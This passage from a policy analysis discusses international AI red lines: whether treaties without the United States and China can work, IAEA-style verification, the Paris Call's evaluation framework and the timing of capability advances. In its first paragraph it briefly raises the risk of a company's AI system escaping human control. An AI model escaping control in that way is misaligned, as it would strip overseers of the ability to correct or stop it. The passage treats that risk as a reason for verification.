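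People who think catastrophic risks need verified commitments from the United States and China can draw on that contrast. If one company's system could escape human control, or one machine could start a nuclear war, compliance by a hundred states that own neither barely reduces the danger. Signatures without inspection are not enough either. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s, which had no inspectors, and ran a large secret germ weapons programme while it was a member.

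The organisers accept much of this argument. They want "clear and verifiable" red lines and an independent body, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that companies keep to them. They also describe red lines as the minimum that rivals can agree on. Agreement is plausible for nuclear launch, where Washington and Beijing already agree in principle, but much less so for mass surveillance or capability limits. It is also unclear how inspectors would enter American or Chinese laboratories if those governments stayed out.

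The disagreement partly disappears when each red line is considered separately. A treaty without the United States could plausibly influence American surveillance, because violations are survivable, victims can speak out and European regulators can withhold benefits. A coalition could not itself enforce red lines on nuclear launch or AI capabilities, but it could usefully develop definitions, tests and inspection methods for the great powers to adopt. The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call is a modest start.

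Timing is another reason to demand verified commitments on capability. The pressure Bower describes worked on American mine policy over about 25 years. But according to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in AI training methods, with AI contributing to the discoveries, could come as early as 2027.
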